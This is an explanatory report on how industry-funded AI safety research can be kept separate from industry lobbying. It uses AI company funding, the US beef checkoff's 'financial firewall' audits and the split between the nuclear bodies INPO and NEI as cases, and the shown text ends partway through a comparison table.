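# Separating industry advocacy from industry-funded AI safety research: firewall designs and their limits

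## What is being separated, and what a firewall is

Companies that make a hazardous product often pay for research into its hazards through a shared fund or institute. The same companies usually also pay to influence the laws that govern the product. A firewall is a set of rules meant to keep these two activities apart. Industries as different as beef and nuclear power have tried versions of it, and the companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence now face the same problem.

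OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is an example. It joined Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and some philanthropic partners in committing more than $10 million to the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent researchers (The Decoder, *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development" (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). The group spent millions on at least 48 congressional races while OpenAI executives were publicly calling for federal safety rules. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders gave the group another $50 million.

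According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*, OpenAI said that it had not given to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has visibility into its operations. Leading the Future denies that it opposes state AI laws. It told CNBC that it had supported New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, though it also spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who helped lead that law, in large part because he had pushed for a stronger version. Brockman has since called the group a "distraction" at OpenAI and backed out of a second $25 million gift, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

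This is funder overlap, meaning that the same companies or people pay for both the safety programme and the advocacy. It isn't evidence that politics has influenced any grant from the AI Safety Fund, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask what would prevent such influence. The same question arises whichever side the funders support. Anthropic also pays into the fund, and Reuters reports that the company has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and against federal laws that would override state ones.

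### Safety programmes, advocacy and lobbying

A safety programme is research, testing or inspection that firms in an industry jointly fund to reduce harm from the industry's products. The AI Safety Fund is one example, and the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be another. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the planned body as self-regulatory. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without a government agency above it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies intend to operate theirs without such an agency and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

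Advocacy is any paid effort to shape public policy, including issue advertising, election spending and lobbying. Tax and disclosure laws define lobbying more narrowly than everyday usage does, as trying to influence specific legislation or official decisions. The IRS, the US federal tax agency, treats a charity as lobbying if it contacts legislators or their staff about legislation, urges the public to do so, or advocates the adoption or rejection of a bill. This test does not count actions by executive agencies and courts as "legislation", so a charity that presses an agency to soften a testing rule is not lobbying in the tax sense.

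Chung's (2025) guide for Congress, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, lists other activities that may fall outside the definition of lobbying: publishing nonpartisan research, discussing broad social issues without discussing specific legislation, and testifying at a legislature's official request. A safety institute could do all of these in the week of a vote and truthfully say that it does not lobby. Conversely, an organisation that never speaks to a legislator may count as lobbying if it gives money to another organisation that does. A promise not to lobby therefore leaves considerable room for political influence and is weaker than a firewall.

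A trade association promotes the common interests of its member firms in one industry, and usually lobbies for them. Transformer's commentary *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* names NetChoice, the BSA and the Chamber of Commerce among the associations that have worked to shape or block AI rules.

### The legal forms

In the United States, what an organisation may do politically depends heavily on its legal form. Four forms recur in disputes over AI money:

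- A charity, or 501(c)(3) after the section of the tax code that exempts it, may do a limited amount of lobbying and may take no part in election campaigns; the public generally does not learn who its donors are.
- A social welfare group, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and may campaign in elections as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, and it too can generally keep its donors' names from the public.
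- A trade association, or 501(c)(6), has the same freedom to lobby and campaign and the same privacy for donors, although the IRS expects its lobbying to be germane to its purpose and may require it to tell members how much of their dues went to politics, or to pay a tax instead.
- A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but may not give them money or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains, and it must disclose its donors.

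Super PACs must disclose their donors, but a social welfare group, or 501(c)(4), can give to a super PAC and be listed as the donor without naming its own funders. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), had given super PACs at least $5.5 million that came from unnamed donors other than Anthropic. Leading the Future discloses its own donors, but it funds a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI, which does not. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, in *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment*, suggests that donors' relative anonymity may help explain why social welfare groups and trade associations have become much more active in campaigns. Anyone measuring funder overlap may therefore be able to see a company's payments to a safety fund but not its payments to an advocacy group.

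An organisation's legal form is also a poor guide to what it does. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' joint safety body, is a 501(c)(6). According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its members' fees fund it, their representatives sit on its board, and it "does not engage in lobbying". The tax code would let it lobby without limit, so this restraint is self-imposed. When the Forum launched, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as a trade organisation that would help craft regulation, and perhaps the first true AI lobby.

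### What a firewall does that other safeguards do not

A firewall is a set of rules meant to stop a funder's political interests from affecting what a safety programme's researchers study, conclude or publish, and to stop the programme's money, findings or reputation from serving the funder's lobbying. Protecting the researchers does not by itself achieve the second aim, because a company can quote a sound study selectively or cite the programme itself as proof that no law is needed.

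People often present other safeguards, such as disclosure, as firewalls. Disclosure lets the public see who paid, but it does not reduce the payer's influence. Leading the Future reports its donors, so the Brockmans' $25 million donation is public, but the group could still spend the money.

Recusal takes one person out of one decision. It works when only that person has the conflict of interest. For example, a board member from OpenAI can leave the room while the others vote on a study of OpenAI's models. It works badly when every company on the board has the same interest, say in lighter inspection, because nobody would be left to vote. An ethics code sets standards for how individuals behave, but it doesn't change who pays or who decides.

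Antitrust safeguards are the easiest to confuse with a firewall, because they too govern what competitors may do together inside a joint body. They are meant to stop rivals from fixing prices or shutting out newcomers. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He worried that the leading firms would entrench their market position. Companies could fully resolve that concern and still use a joint programme's findings to lobby against a safety bill.

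### Six channels of influence

A dispute in Illinois helps show where influence can enter. In May 2026 Build American AI said it supported a state AI bill but criticised one provision, a requirement for third-party audits of frontier models (the most capable AI systems). It argued that such audits could become politicised or ineffective if they ran through bureaucracies without enough expertise. If a joint industry fund had been paying at the time for a study of how well outside auditors detect dangerous behaviour in AI models, both sides would have wanted the result. A company with a stake in the bill would have had six ways to affect or exploit the study.

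Money is the most obvious channel of influence. A funder can cut or delay its payments, and a researcher who hopes for a renewed grant has reason to avoid results the funder would dislike, even if nobody asks for favorable ones. In the other direction, the fund's money could pay for briefings or polling that a lobbying campaign then uses. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written by former officials at two US agencies and a policy scholar, proposes multiyear funding commitments to make it harder for companies to withdraw quietly.

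Funders can also shape research by choosing its questions. A fund for studies of how often auditors make mistakes will produce a different literature from a fund for studies of how often companies' own tests miss what auditors catch, even if every paper is honest. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how the industry influences AI policy. Fifteen pointed to agenda-setting, which includes steering discussion towards or away from particular problems and setting the default measurements, while 13 raised direct advocacy to legislators. Ten described ways in which companies direct academic research agendas or promote particular researchers. These are the perceptions of a small group and don't show how large the effects are, but they suggest that a firewall that covers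 only lobbyists would miss much of what worries people who follow the field.

Individuals can have conflicts of interest. The executive who approves grants may also advise the company's lobbyists, and the researcher may want a job at the company next year. Outside board members help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers under a federal agency. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones, but concerns persist that the public governors' own conflicts of interest shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

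Access to data and models matters more in AI than in most industries. Researchers cannot study audits of a frontier model without access to the model, which the company holds. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that developers can limit what outside evaluators see, or go without their evaluations. Even if a fund handed every grant decision to an independent administrator, a body outside the industry that receives the funders' money and runs the grant process, companies would still control which of the funded studies could go ahead.

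At the publication stage, a funder with the right to review a paper can delay it until after the legislature has voted, or release only the parts that suit the funder. Nine of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed raised this kind of control over information. Moving the work into government does not by itself remove the danger. The Associated Press reports that the US government's own testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to the White House informally.

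The last channel is the programme's reputation. A lobbyist could tell an Illinois committee, perhaps truthfully, that the industry already funds independent research on audits, and argue that a legal requirement is therefore premature. No firewall can prevent a company from citing a published study, and it would be odd to want one that did, since safety research that never reaches a legislator is of limited use. The rules can, however, keep the programme's name out of lobbying material, deny the funder's policy staff an early look at results, and keep researchers out of the funder's meetings with legislators.

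### Why let industry pay at all

Refusing industry money would rule out much of this. Governments can pay instead. Britain announced in October 2026 that it would invest a further £120 million in its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In countries with so little public funding, industry money may be the only way to get large-scale testing soon.

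Expertise is probably the best argument for involving companies. Wei and colleagues, who study the harm industry influence can do, still call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable" because regulators need technical knowledge and information about what companies are doing. Nguyen and colleagues say the ability to test frontier models is increasingly concentrated in the private sector. The same is true of computing power. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis argues for a US standards body modeled on FINRA and likely funded mostly by industry, so that it can hire world-class specialists and afford the computing power for large-scale tests. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies the body would examine.

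A voluntary body can also start work before a legislature has agreed on anything. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would begin by voluntarily sharing models up to 30 days before release, the body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and a legal requirement would follow once the process had proved effective. Another argument is that, in fairness, the firms that create a risk and profit from it should pay for studying it. This is a reason to make them pay, but it gives them no claim to choose the research. A levy, a compulsory payment set by law and spent on a stated purpose, would satisfy the fairness argument just as well as a voluntary fund.

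People distrust industry-funded safety research mainly because the funder has a stake in the results. Reuters notes that federal safety requirements could hurt profits if they delay new models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Nguyen and colleagues compare company-funded evaluation to credit ratings before 2008, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. That arrangement undermined public trust during the financial crisis. They also expect allied governments to be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body arbitrate international standards. Industry funding could bias research towards strict rules too. Wei and colleagues summarise the classic economic account of regulatory capture, in which established firms support strict regulation because it keeps out new competitors. If leading companies paid for a finding, it deserves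 the same scrutiny whether it supports strict or lenient rules.

Safety research can use industry's expert staff and computing power without letting companies pick the questions or approve the results. Nguyen and colleagues build their design on this point. Only non-industry money would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, companies would fund the shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Hassabis proposes a partial separation, with independent experts on the board of a body that would consult companies on its early tests but eventually develop tests without them. Access is harder to separate from control because the companies keep the models regardless of who funds the research. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore write funding and access into the same agreement, including access to systems that a company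 uses internally but has not released.

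## Ring-fenced money: the lobbying ban in the US beef programme

The cheapest firewall keeps research and lobbying in one organisation, which may spend the research money only on stated uses and must account for it separately. This arrangement, called ring-fencing, avoids the cost of founding an institute or hiring a second staff. But because the researchers share a chief executive, an office and a payroll with the lobbyists, the firewall is no more reliable than the bookkeeping.

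The American beef checkoff has worked this way for decades. It is a levy on cattle sales that pays for advertising and research, and its largest contractor also lobbies for the beef industry. The case can't settle whether a lobbying contractor biases scientific findings, because much of the work is marketing and the research covers product development as well as food safety. It is still a good test of the accounting, because outside accountants and federal auditors have both examined the programme and ranchers have fought over their results ever since.

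### From the cattle sale to the contractor

Congress created the checkoff, a levy on cattle sales, in 1985. The levy is $1 for each animal sold, according to Weaver (2025) in *HJ 52 MT Cattle Industry Study*, a background paper for Montana's legislature. Fifty cents goes to national research, education and promotion, and the other fifty cents stays in the state where the sale took place. Importers also pay. Cattle sellers cannot opt out of the levy, which the Supreme Court has upheld.

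The national share goes to the Cattlemen's Beef Board. The Secretary of Agriculture appoints the Board's members from cattle producers and importers, and the Agriculture Department's Agricultural Marketing Service oversees it. A 20-member operating committee decides which projects to fund.

The Board may not use checkoff money to influence government policy, except to recommend changes to the federal order that governs the checkoff, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 7, Agriculture*. But the U.S. Code also requires the committee to contract with "established national nonprofit industry-governed organizations", which are very likely to be trade associations, and so to lobby. According to Beef Loving Texans (2025), a Texas beef promotion body, ranchers wanted their money to pay for programmes rather than overhead, so Congress capped the Board's administrative spending and sent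 the work to existing organisations.

The main contractor is the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, formed in 1996 when a policy organisation called the National Cattlemen's Association merged with a marketing body, the National Live Stock and Meat Board. The association has a Policy Division that lobbies, and it also houses the Federation of State Beef Councils, which represents the state bodies that collect the levy and fills half the seats on the operating committee. R-CALF USA's *Complaint Regarding Absurd OIG Beef Checkoff Program Report* (2013) objects that the contractor therefore controls half of the committee that awards its contracts. R-CALF is a rival ranchers' group and a fierce critic of the association, but the overlap in seats is documented.

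The National Cattlemen's Beef Association denies that it and the checkoff are the same thing. Its *Beef Checkoff Myth vs. Fact* (2023) describes it as one contractor, which competes for work each year and is reimbursed only for its costs. The association was still applying in December 2025, when it asked for money to support producers and prepare for crises that could damage confidence in beef (National Cattlemen's Beef Association, 2025). There are other contractors, but the money is unevenly divided. Farm and Dairy's *The gift that keeps on giving*, a column hostile to the association, cites a government figure that the checkoff supplied 82.3 per cent of the association's funding from 2008 to 2010.

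### How the financial firewall works

Both bodies call the barrier between checkoff money and lobbying the "financial firewall". The association first proposes a project in an Authorization Request. If the committee and the Agriculture Department approve it, the association does the work and pays the bills from its own funds. Greg Hanes, the Beef Board's chief executive, writes in *Beef Checkoff* that the Board reimburses a contractor only after reviewing invoices and documents that show the money went to the approved purpose.

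Staff time is the largest item to track. Every employee of the association records the working day in 15-minute entries, each with a project code, according to National Cattlemen (2024), the association's own publication. Employees submit time sheets twice a month. An accountant at the association checks them, then the Beef Board's staff do the same, and the association's compliance officer tests the whole procedure every year. Agri-Pulse's *NCBA responds to CBB allegations of misusing beef checkoff funds* reports that in 2010 the association kept separate bank accounts and had more than 8,000 codes for time and expenses.

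A food safety researcher's salary is easy to assign to one account, but the accounts department, computer network and chief executive serve both researchers and lobbyists. The association puts these shared costs into an overhead pool, which its contract divides by staff hours. If employees log 70 per cent of their hours to checkoff work, the checkoff pays 70 per cent of the pool. Each time sheet therefore helps determine the ranchers' share of all the shared costs, as well as which project is charged for the employee's pay.

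The system depends on people classifying their own work correctly, and some work is hard to classify. In September 2008 three employees charged the checkoff for meetings about country-of-origin labeling, a rule that requires shops to tell customers where meat comes from. The association has lobbied hard against that rule. It told the Beef Board that the rule was law by then and the staff were only helping retailers comply, and the Board accepted the explanation. The explanation may well be right, but the Board could not tell from the topic of the meetings whether they belonged to the checkoff or to lobbying, so it had to rely on the association's later account of what people discussed.

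By convention, the association splits its officers' travel expenses equally between the Federation and the Policy Division. It did this with a $1,435 bill that included a trip to the White House. The Board accepted the split, reasoning that officers' trips usually concern both sides and are very difficult to divide. An equal split is reasonable if nobody knows the true proportion, but it doesn't measure how much of the trip was lobbying.

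### The accountants' review of 2010

In 2010 the Beef Board brought in an accounting firm, Clifton Gunderson, to check what the association had charged to the checkoff between October 2007 and February 2010. According to AgWeb's *Cattle Group Accused of Misusing Money*, this was the first time in recent years that outsiders had done the review rather than the Board's own staff. The Board published the results. The association's president, Steve Foglesong, called the publication highly unusual and said the two bodies had previously worked out their differences in private.

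Agri-Pulse's *Cattlemen's Beef Board report charges NCBA with 'improper' use of checkoff funds* describes what the accountants found in the samples they checked. Of 45 overhead items, five did not belong in the pool, and the accountants could not decide on another nine because the documentation was poor. They read the time reports of 25 employees for five separate months and found numerous entries with the wrong code or inadequate support. Of 25 travel items, 18 lacked a clear business purpose. The files for two subcontractors contained no evidence of competitive bidding, which the association's policy required.

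Most of the individual sums were small. The Cattlemen's Beef Board's draft *Resolutions to the Issues Identified by the Agreed-Upon Procedures* (2012) shows how each disputed charge arose. The association had put legal bills for maintaining its own trademarks and registrations into the overhead pool. An employee flew to Washington to work on the computer network and charged $1,418 to the information technology code, so the checkoff reimbursed much of the cost of a trip that served the lobbying office. One employee charged the checkoff for time at a charity golf tournament. A senior staff member claimed $3,592 for travel by his wife and child.

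One item concerned a senior staff member who, from April 2009, had coded all his time to the overhead pool, including time on trips to Washington and at membership events. The association replied that the Beef Board had approved this and had received everyone's time codes each month without ever questioning his. The Board denied approving it. But if the association was right about the monthly reports, the routine check had let the same error through for months, until an outside review stopped it.

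The Board concluded that the association had "breached the financial firewall". According to AgWeb, the money in many cases covered administrative costs of the lobbying division, though it did not go directly to lobbying legislators. The association acknowledged some mistakes, which it called unintentional and blamed on unclear guidelines. It also pointed out that a charge is not improper just because an accountant could not establish whether it was proper. That is a fair point, but the contract made the association responsible for documentation.

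The association at first expected to repay less than $20,000, but Shipp reports in *NCBA Settles Discrepancies with CBB* that it eventually agreed to repay nearly $217,000. The draft resolutions suggest why the amount grew. When the Board found an error in a sampled charge, it often required the association to find and correct every similar charge over the whole period, then recalculate the overhead that the checkoff had paid. R-CALF cites a former Board chairman's claim that staff later found another $39,000. R-CALF puts the total above $305,000, but $217,000 and $39,000 add up to only about $256,000.

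The Organization for Competitive Markets' *Basis for OCM's FOIA Claim Regarding Beef Checkoff Program* says the accountants examined only one per cent of the spending and time cards, the equivalent of nine days. Multiplying the errors they found by a hundred would not give a sound estimate of the total, because the repayment already covered whole categories of spending beyond the sample, and because the Board reportedly chose where to look. R-CALF recounts a call in which the head of the Agricultural Marketing Service said that the Board had known where improper charges were most likely. The $217,000 repayment was less than 0.2 per cent of the roughly $127 million in assessments that the Board received over the three fiscal years, but that percentage isn't an error rate, since nobody had examined most of the spending.

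The association hired a compliance officer, and the Beef Board tightened its guidelines. By early 2011 the Board and the Agriculture Department had approved the corrections, and Drovers' *Groups Say NCBA, Checkoff Financial Firewall is Functioning* quotes the Board's acting chief executive as saying that the firewall was intact. The Organization for Competitive Markets' *The other shoe drops* alleges that powerful cattle groups forced out the Board's president and chief executive in reprisal for the review. The organisation has long opposed the association and provides no documents to support the claim. If the claim is true, the people who policed the firewall depended on the industry for their jobs.

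### The Inspector General's audit

The Agriculture Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, began an audit in 2011 and published it in March 2013. The auditors examined spending from 2008 to 2010, nearly the same years the accountants had covered. They drew a random sample worth $20.5 million and, according to R-CALF USA's *Supplemental Complaint and Request for Correction of Information* (2013), reported no improper transactions in it.

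The auditors' main conclusions were that the association's relationship with the Beef Board complied with the law and that there was no evidence for specific allegations of misuse (Agri-Pulse, 2013). They criticised the Agriculture Department instead. Its Agricultural Marketing Service reviewed the Board's management only when a complaint or problem arose, according to Investigate Midwest's *Lack of review of the beef board management leads to complex relationships* (2013). In one case the Board had paid an advertising agency $280,000 without requiring details of how it would bill. The auditors recommended regular management reviews, oversight procedures written for the Beef Board, and more transparent documents.

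R-CALF called the audit a "colossal whitewash" and raised a serious objection. The auditors had said that the Board spent its funds legally, yet they acknowledged that the association had just repaid $216,944 of improper charges from the same years. Both statements could be true only if repayment made the original charges legal.

It also complained that the auditors had re-examined spending that the accountants had already checked. This is partly right. A second look at the same years was unlikely to find much, and 26 ranchers' and farmers' groups had asked for an audit that reached further back. But although a targeted search is better for catching errors, a random sample can show how common they are across all the spending. The auditors' clean sample is some evidence that improper charges were not widespread, at least those that an auditor could recognise from the paperwork.

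The Inspector General withdrew the audit in July 2013 and published a corrected version on 31 January 2014. Each side claimed to have won. R-CALF USA (2014) announced that the Inspector General had withdrawn the finding that the association spent the money properly. Meat+Poultry's *USDA affirms 2013 checkoff audit* reported that the corrected version reaffirmed the original, and the Beef Board's chairman said he was delighted.

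The quotations in the two accounts are compatible. The corrected audit gave "no cause to question" whether the contractual relationship between the Board and the association complied with the law, which is softer than the first version but still favourable. The Inspector General told R-CALF that the auditors had not performed all the necessary procedures on the spending and so "could not determine that all funds were collected, distributed, and expended" lawfully. Weak oversight had left officials with "reduced assurance". So R-CALF was right that the audit no longer cleared the spending, and the Board was right that nobody had found new wrongdoing. The Inspector General also explained that the audit had only ever concerned the department's oversight, not the association's books.

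The Organization for Competitive Markets then sued for the audit records, with help from the Humane Society. It says internal emails described an earlier draft whose findings were too "crazy" to publish, and that this draft rated as much as 25 per cent of checkoff funds "vulnerable to misuse". A litigant chose these excerpts, the draft's findings may have been wrong, and "vulnerable" doesn't mean that anybody misused the money. Outsiders have had little chance to judge because, by the organisation's count, the department blacked out nearly 12,200 of 12,341 pages of financial records as confidential. The association joined the case after learning that its ledgers were among them.

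Formal oversight improved. The Agriculture Department now requires a management review of each checkoff board every three years, and Perishable News' *Clean Management Review For Beef Board* reports that the review of the Beef Board produced "no reportable findings". Congress's audit office, GAO, later recommended that these reviews also sample subcontracts, and the department complied.

The state half of the levy is harder to follow. Farm Action, a group that campaigns against corporate power in farming, asked for the department's records on state beef councils. Its *Investigation Reveals USDA's Failure to Prevent Checkoff Program Abuse* reports that the Montana Beef Council kept submitting financial audits and marketing plans, but that the records contain no evidence that the department approved the council's advertising after 2020. The department had not finished answering the request,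 so it may have given approvals that don't appear in those records. Even so, ranchers have little reason to trust that the department is checking if it can't readily produce its approvals.

### What auditors can find, and what they cannot

The beef dispute tends to mix two problems that an invented example helps to separate. Suppose an association pays for a research programme with ring-fenced money and for lobbying with its members' dues. Its staff work 60,000 hours a year on research and 40,000 on lobbying. Rent, computers, accounting and the chief executive's office cost $10 million. The association splits this overhead in proportion to staff hours, so the research account pays $6 million and the lobbying account pays $4 million.

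Suppose staff recode 10,000 lobbying hours, ten per cent of all hours, as research. The research account's share rises from 60 to 70 per cent and its bill from $6 million to $7 million. The lobbying account then has an extra $1 million to spend on lobbying, even though the research account has not paid for any meetings with legislators and every invoice it helped to pay, for rent or software, is genuine. The wages for the 10,000 hours would also move to the research account, on top of the $1 million.

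This is misallocation, because the association has charged the research account for lobbying costs. Auditors can find it because somebody did spend those hours on lobbying, and calendars, emails, travel records or colleagues may show it. In the example, a quarter of the lobbying hours are missing from the lobbying account, which a competent auditor ought to notice. A shift of one per cent of hours would be much easier to miss and would still move $100,000.

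Fungibility means that money restricted to one use frees other money for another, even when the accounts contain no false entries. In the example with honest time sheets, suppose that the association would need $7 million of overhead to run its lobbying operation alone, since even a small organisation needs an office, an accounts department and a chief executive, and that a separate research institute would need $8 million.

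| Arrangement | Research account pays for overhead | Lobbying account pays for overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared organisation, honest time sheets | $6 million | $4 million |
| Shared organisation, 10,000 hours recoded | $7 million | $3 million |
| Two separate organisations | $8 million | $7 million |

The lobbying side saves $3 million a year by sharing an organisation with the research programme, even though everybody has filled in their time sheets correctly. The saving is the difference between what lobbying costs now and what it would cost if the research programme were housed elsewhere. An auditor has nothing to disallow, because that hypothetical cost doesn't appear in any ledger.

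In their more careful statements, critics of the beef programme argue that checkoff money supports lobbying indirectly, by sustaining the association that lobbies. The Organization for Competitive Markets accepts that one can say checkoff money itself has not paid for lobbying, but calls it the "lifeblood" of an association that gets over 80 per cent of its revenue from the checkoff. R-CALF complained to the Inspector General that the checkoff paid 60 to 70 per cent of the association's overhead. If that share matches the hours that staff spend on checkoff work, it is proper under the contract. Such a share also means that the lobbyists work in an organisation several times larger than its members' dues would support.

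The argument has limits. Sharing also saves money for research, $2 million in the example, as Congress intended when it told the Board to use existing organisations. How much the savings add to lobbying depends on what the lobbying side would have done without them. If members would have paid the full $7 million to lobby anyway, sharing lets them either lobby more or pay lower dues, and only the first gives the industry more influence. The National Cattlemen's Association lobbied before the merger of 1996, so without today's arrangement there would probably still be a beef lobby, but a smaller one, though nobody has measured by how much.

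The association has a strong defence against the charge of misallocation. It pays for an elaborate system of time records, it repaid the amounts the review identified, and the Board accepted its coding of several disputed items after the association explained them. No auditor has shown that checkoff money paid a lobbyist to lobby. But the charge of fungibility would stand even if every time sheet were perfect.

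Time sheets also cannot protect the programme's reputation. R-CALF told the Inspector General that a farm newspaper had used the checkoff's logo in July 2010 in a way that supported the association's opposition to a proposed federal rule. The auditors considered the complaint and found no evidence of a violation. But a firewall based on cost codes tracks only spending, so it cannot detect lobbying that draws on the programme's credibility without using its money.

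### The proposal to bar contractors that lobby

If the problem is that one organisation does both lobbying and checkoff work, the obvious remedy is to separate the two. In 1999 the USDA Office of Inspector General recommended an "appropriate separation" between the pork checkoff's board and its main contractor, the National Pork Producers Council. In 2013 R-CALF asked the government for a stricter separation in beef, which would make every lobbying group ineligible for checkoff contracts, turn the Federation into an independent body, and let the Beef Board carry out programmes directly.

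The Opportunities for Fairness in Farming Act of 2025 would write much of this into law. The House version dates from 20 May 2025 (LegiPlex, *Opportunities for Fairness in Farming Act of 2025*, 2025), and the Senate version followed a day later. The bill would bar any checkoff board with more than $20 million a year in revenue from contracting with an organisation that lobbies on agriculture (PolicySoup, *Opportunities for Fairness in Farming Act of 2025*, 2025). The Beef Board took in about twice that much in the years the Inspector General audited. The bill would also forbid conflicts of interest and require regular federal audits. It would apply well beyond beef. National Taxpayers Union's *Nearly $1 Billion in Mandatory Fees on Agricultural Producers* puts the annual total for all checkoffs close to $1 billion and reports that a group of Wisconsin farmers has sued the dairy programme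 over its spending.

Congress has not passed the fairness bill. At the end of July 2026, the tracker Modern Action still showed the Senate version in the agriculture committee, where it was sent on the day it was introduced. An earlier bill of the same name, introduced in 2023, did not become law. A weaker measure in the House farm bill has advanced further, reaching the Senate on 19 May 2026 according to LegiScan's *US HB7567* (2026). It would require checkoff programmes to publish their audits, budgets and evaluations. In *A Farm Bill Passed the House*, Farm Action welcomes the disclosure but says that real reform still requires the fairness bill. The disclosure rule is not yet law either, as the Senate's agriculture committee took up its own draft of the farm bill in August, according to Farm to Table New Mexico's *September 2026 Farm Bill Update* (2026).

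Publishing budgets would help ranchers catch misallocation, and would have spared the Organization for Competitive Markets some years of litigation. Only the ban on contracts addresses fungibility, because it would force the lobbying side to pay for its own office and chief executive. But ranchers would lose the savings from shared overhead, and the Board would have to replace its most experienced contractor. The association would most likely respond by moving its checkoff work into a new organisation, and the value of the ban would then depend on whether that organisation had its own leaders.

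## Separate organisations: the US nuclear and electricity industries

The beef bill would require lobbyists and checkoff contractors to work in different organisations. American nuclear utilities already separate inspection from lobbying in this way. They pay the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their reactors and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) to lobby for the industry. Each has its own chief executive, staff and budget, so the lobbyists don't save money by sharing an office with the inspectors, and nobody has to decide whether to charge a trip to the inspection or lobbying account. But the same companies help fund both bodies, and utility executives sit on both boards.

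### How INPO inspects the companies that pay for it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That October a presidential commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, and by December the utilities had founded INPO. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since. It now has 22 members, whose dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million. These figures are INPO's own, from its part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

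An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. The largest reviews bring in 18 to 25 experts, some of them from other utilities. The teams watch people at work in areas such as maintenance, radiation protection and training, and see how the control-room crew handles simulated emergencies. NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO's teams use standards that INPO writes with the industry. These standards often go further than the rules and also cover how well managers lead. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview with Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

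At the end of a visit, the utility's chief executive learns the plant's grade, from 1 (excellent) to 5. The grades grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, for which INPO prepared a set of indicators for every plant. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as performance at which the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced. As of 2007, no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

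INPO has no power to fine a member or close a reactor. If a plant fails to improve, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, though it had never done so by 2007. The threat is serious mainly because of insurance. The utilities' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's evaluation reports, and the results affect members' premiums. A suspended utility would also find it harder to get cover. The head of a badly run plant also has to meet the other chief executives at INPO's annual conference, knowing that an accident at that plant would hurt all their companies.

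Utility executives govern the system, except for training accreditation. INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of member companies, while a council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry can only advise. A separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether a plant's training programmes meet the standard, and in 2007 no more than two of the five people on each panel could represent utilities. In 2006 it renewed 148 programmes and put another 12, at two plants, on probation. Both plants had to invest considerably before the board renewed their programmes. An industry-funded body can evidently make decisions that cost its funders money, at least when outsiders hold the majority.

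INPO cooperates with the regulator, the NRC, under a written agreement, with versions signed in 2007 (INPO and NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement*) and 2013. NRC staff may watch some INPO evaluations if the plant's owner agrees, and the NRC uses operating data that INPO collects. When INPO discovers a violation of federal rules, it tells the utility, which is supposed to report it. If the utility doesn't, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. This duty stops members from using INPO's confidentiality to hide a known violation, but it applies only if INPO recognises the problem as a violation.

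### INPO beside the Nuclear Energy Institute

NEI's *Leadership* describes the institute's governing bodies, and *Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI)* (Stewart, 2025) gives the size of its membership. The two organisations look quite different on paper.

| | INPO | NEI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal type | Charity | Trade association |
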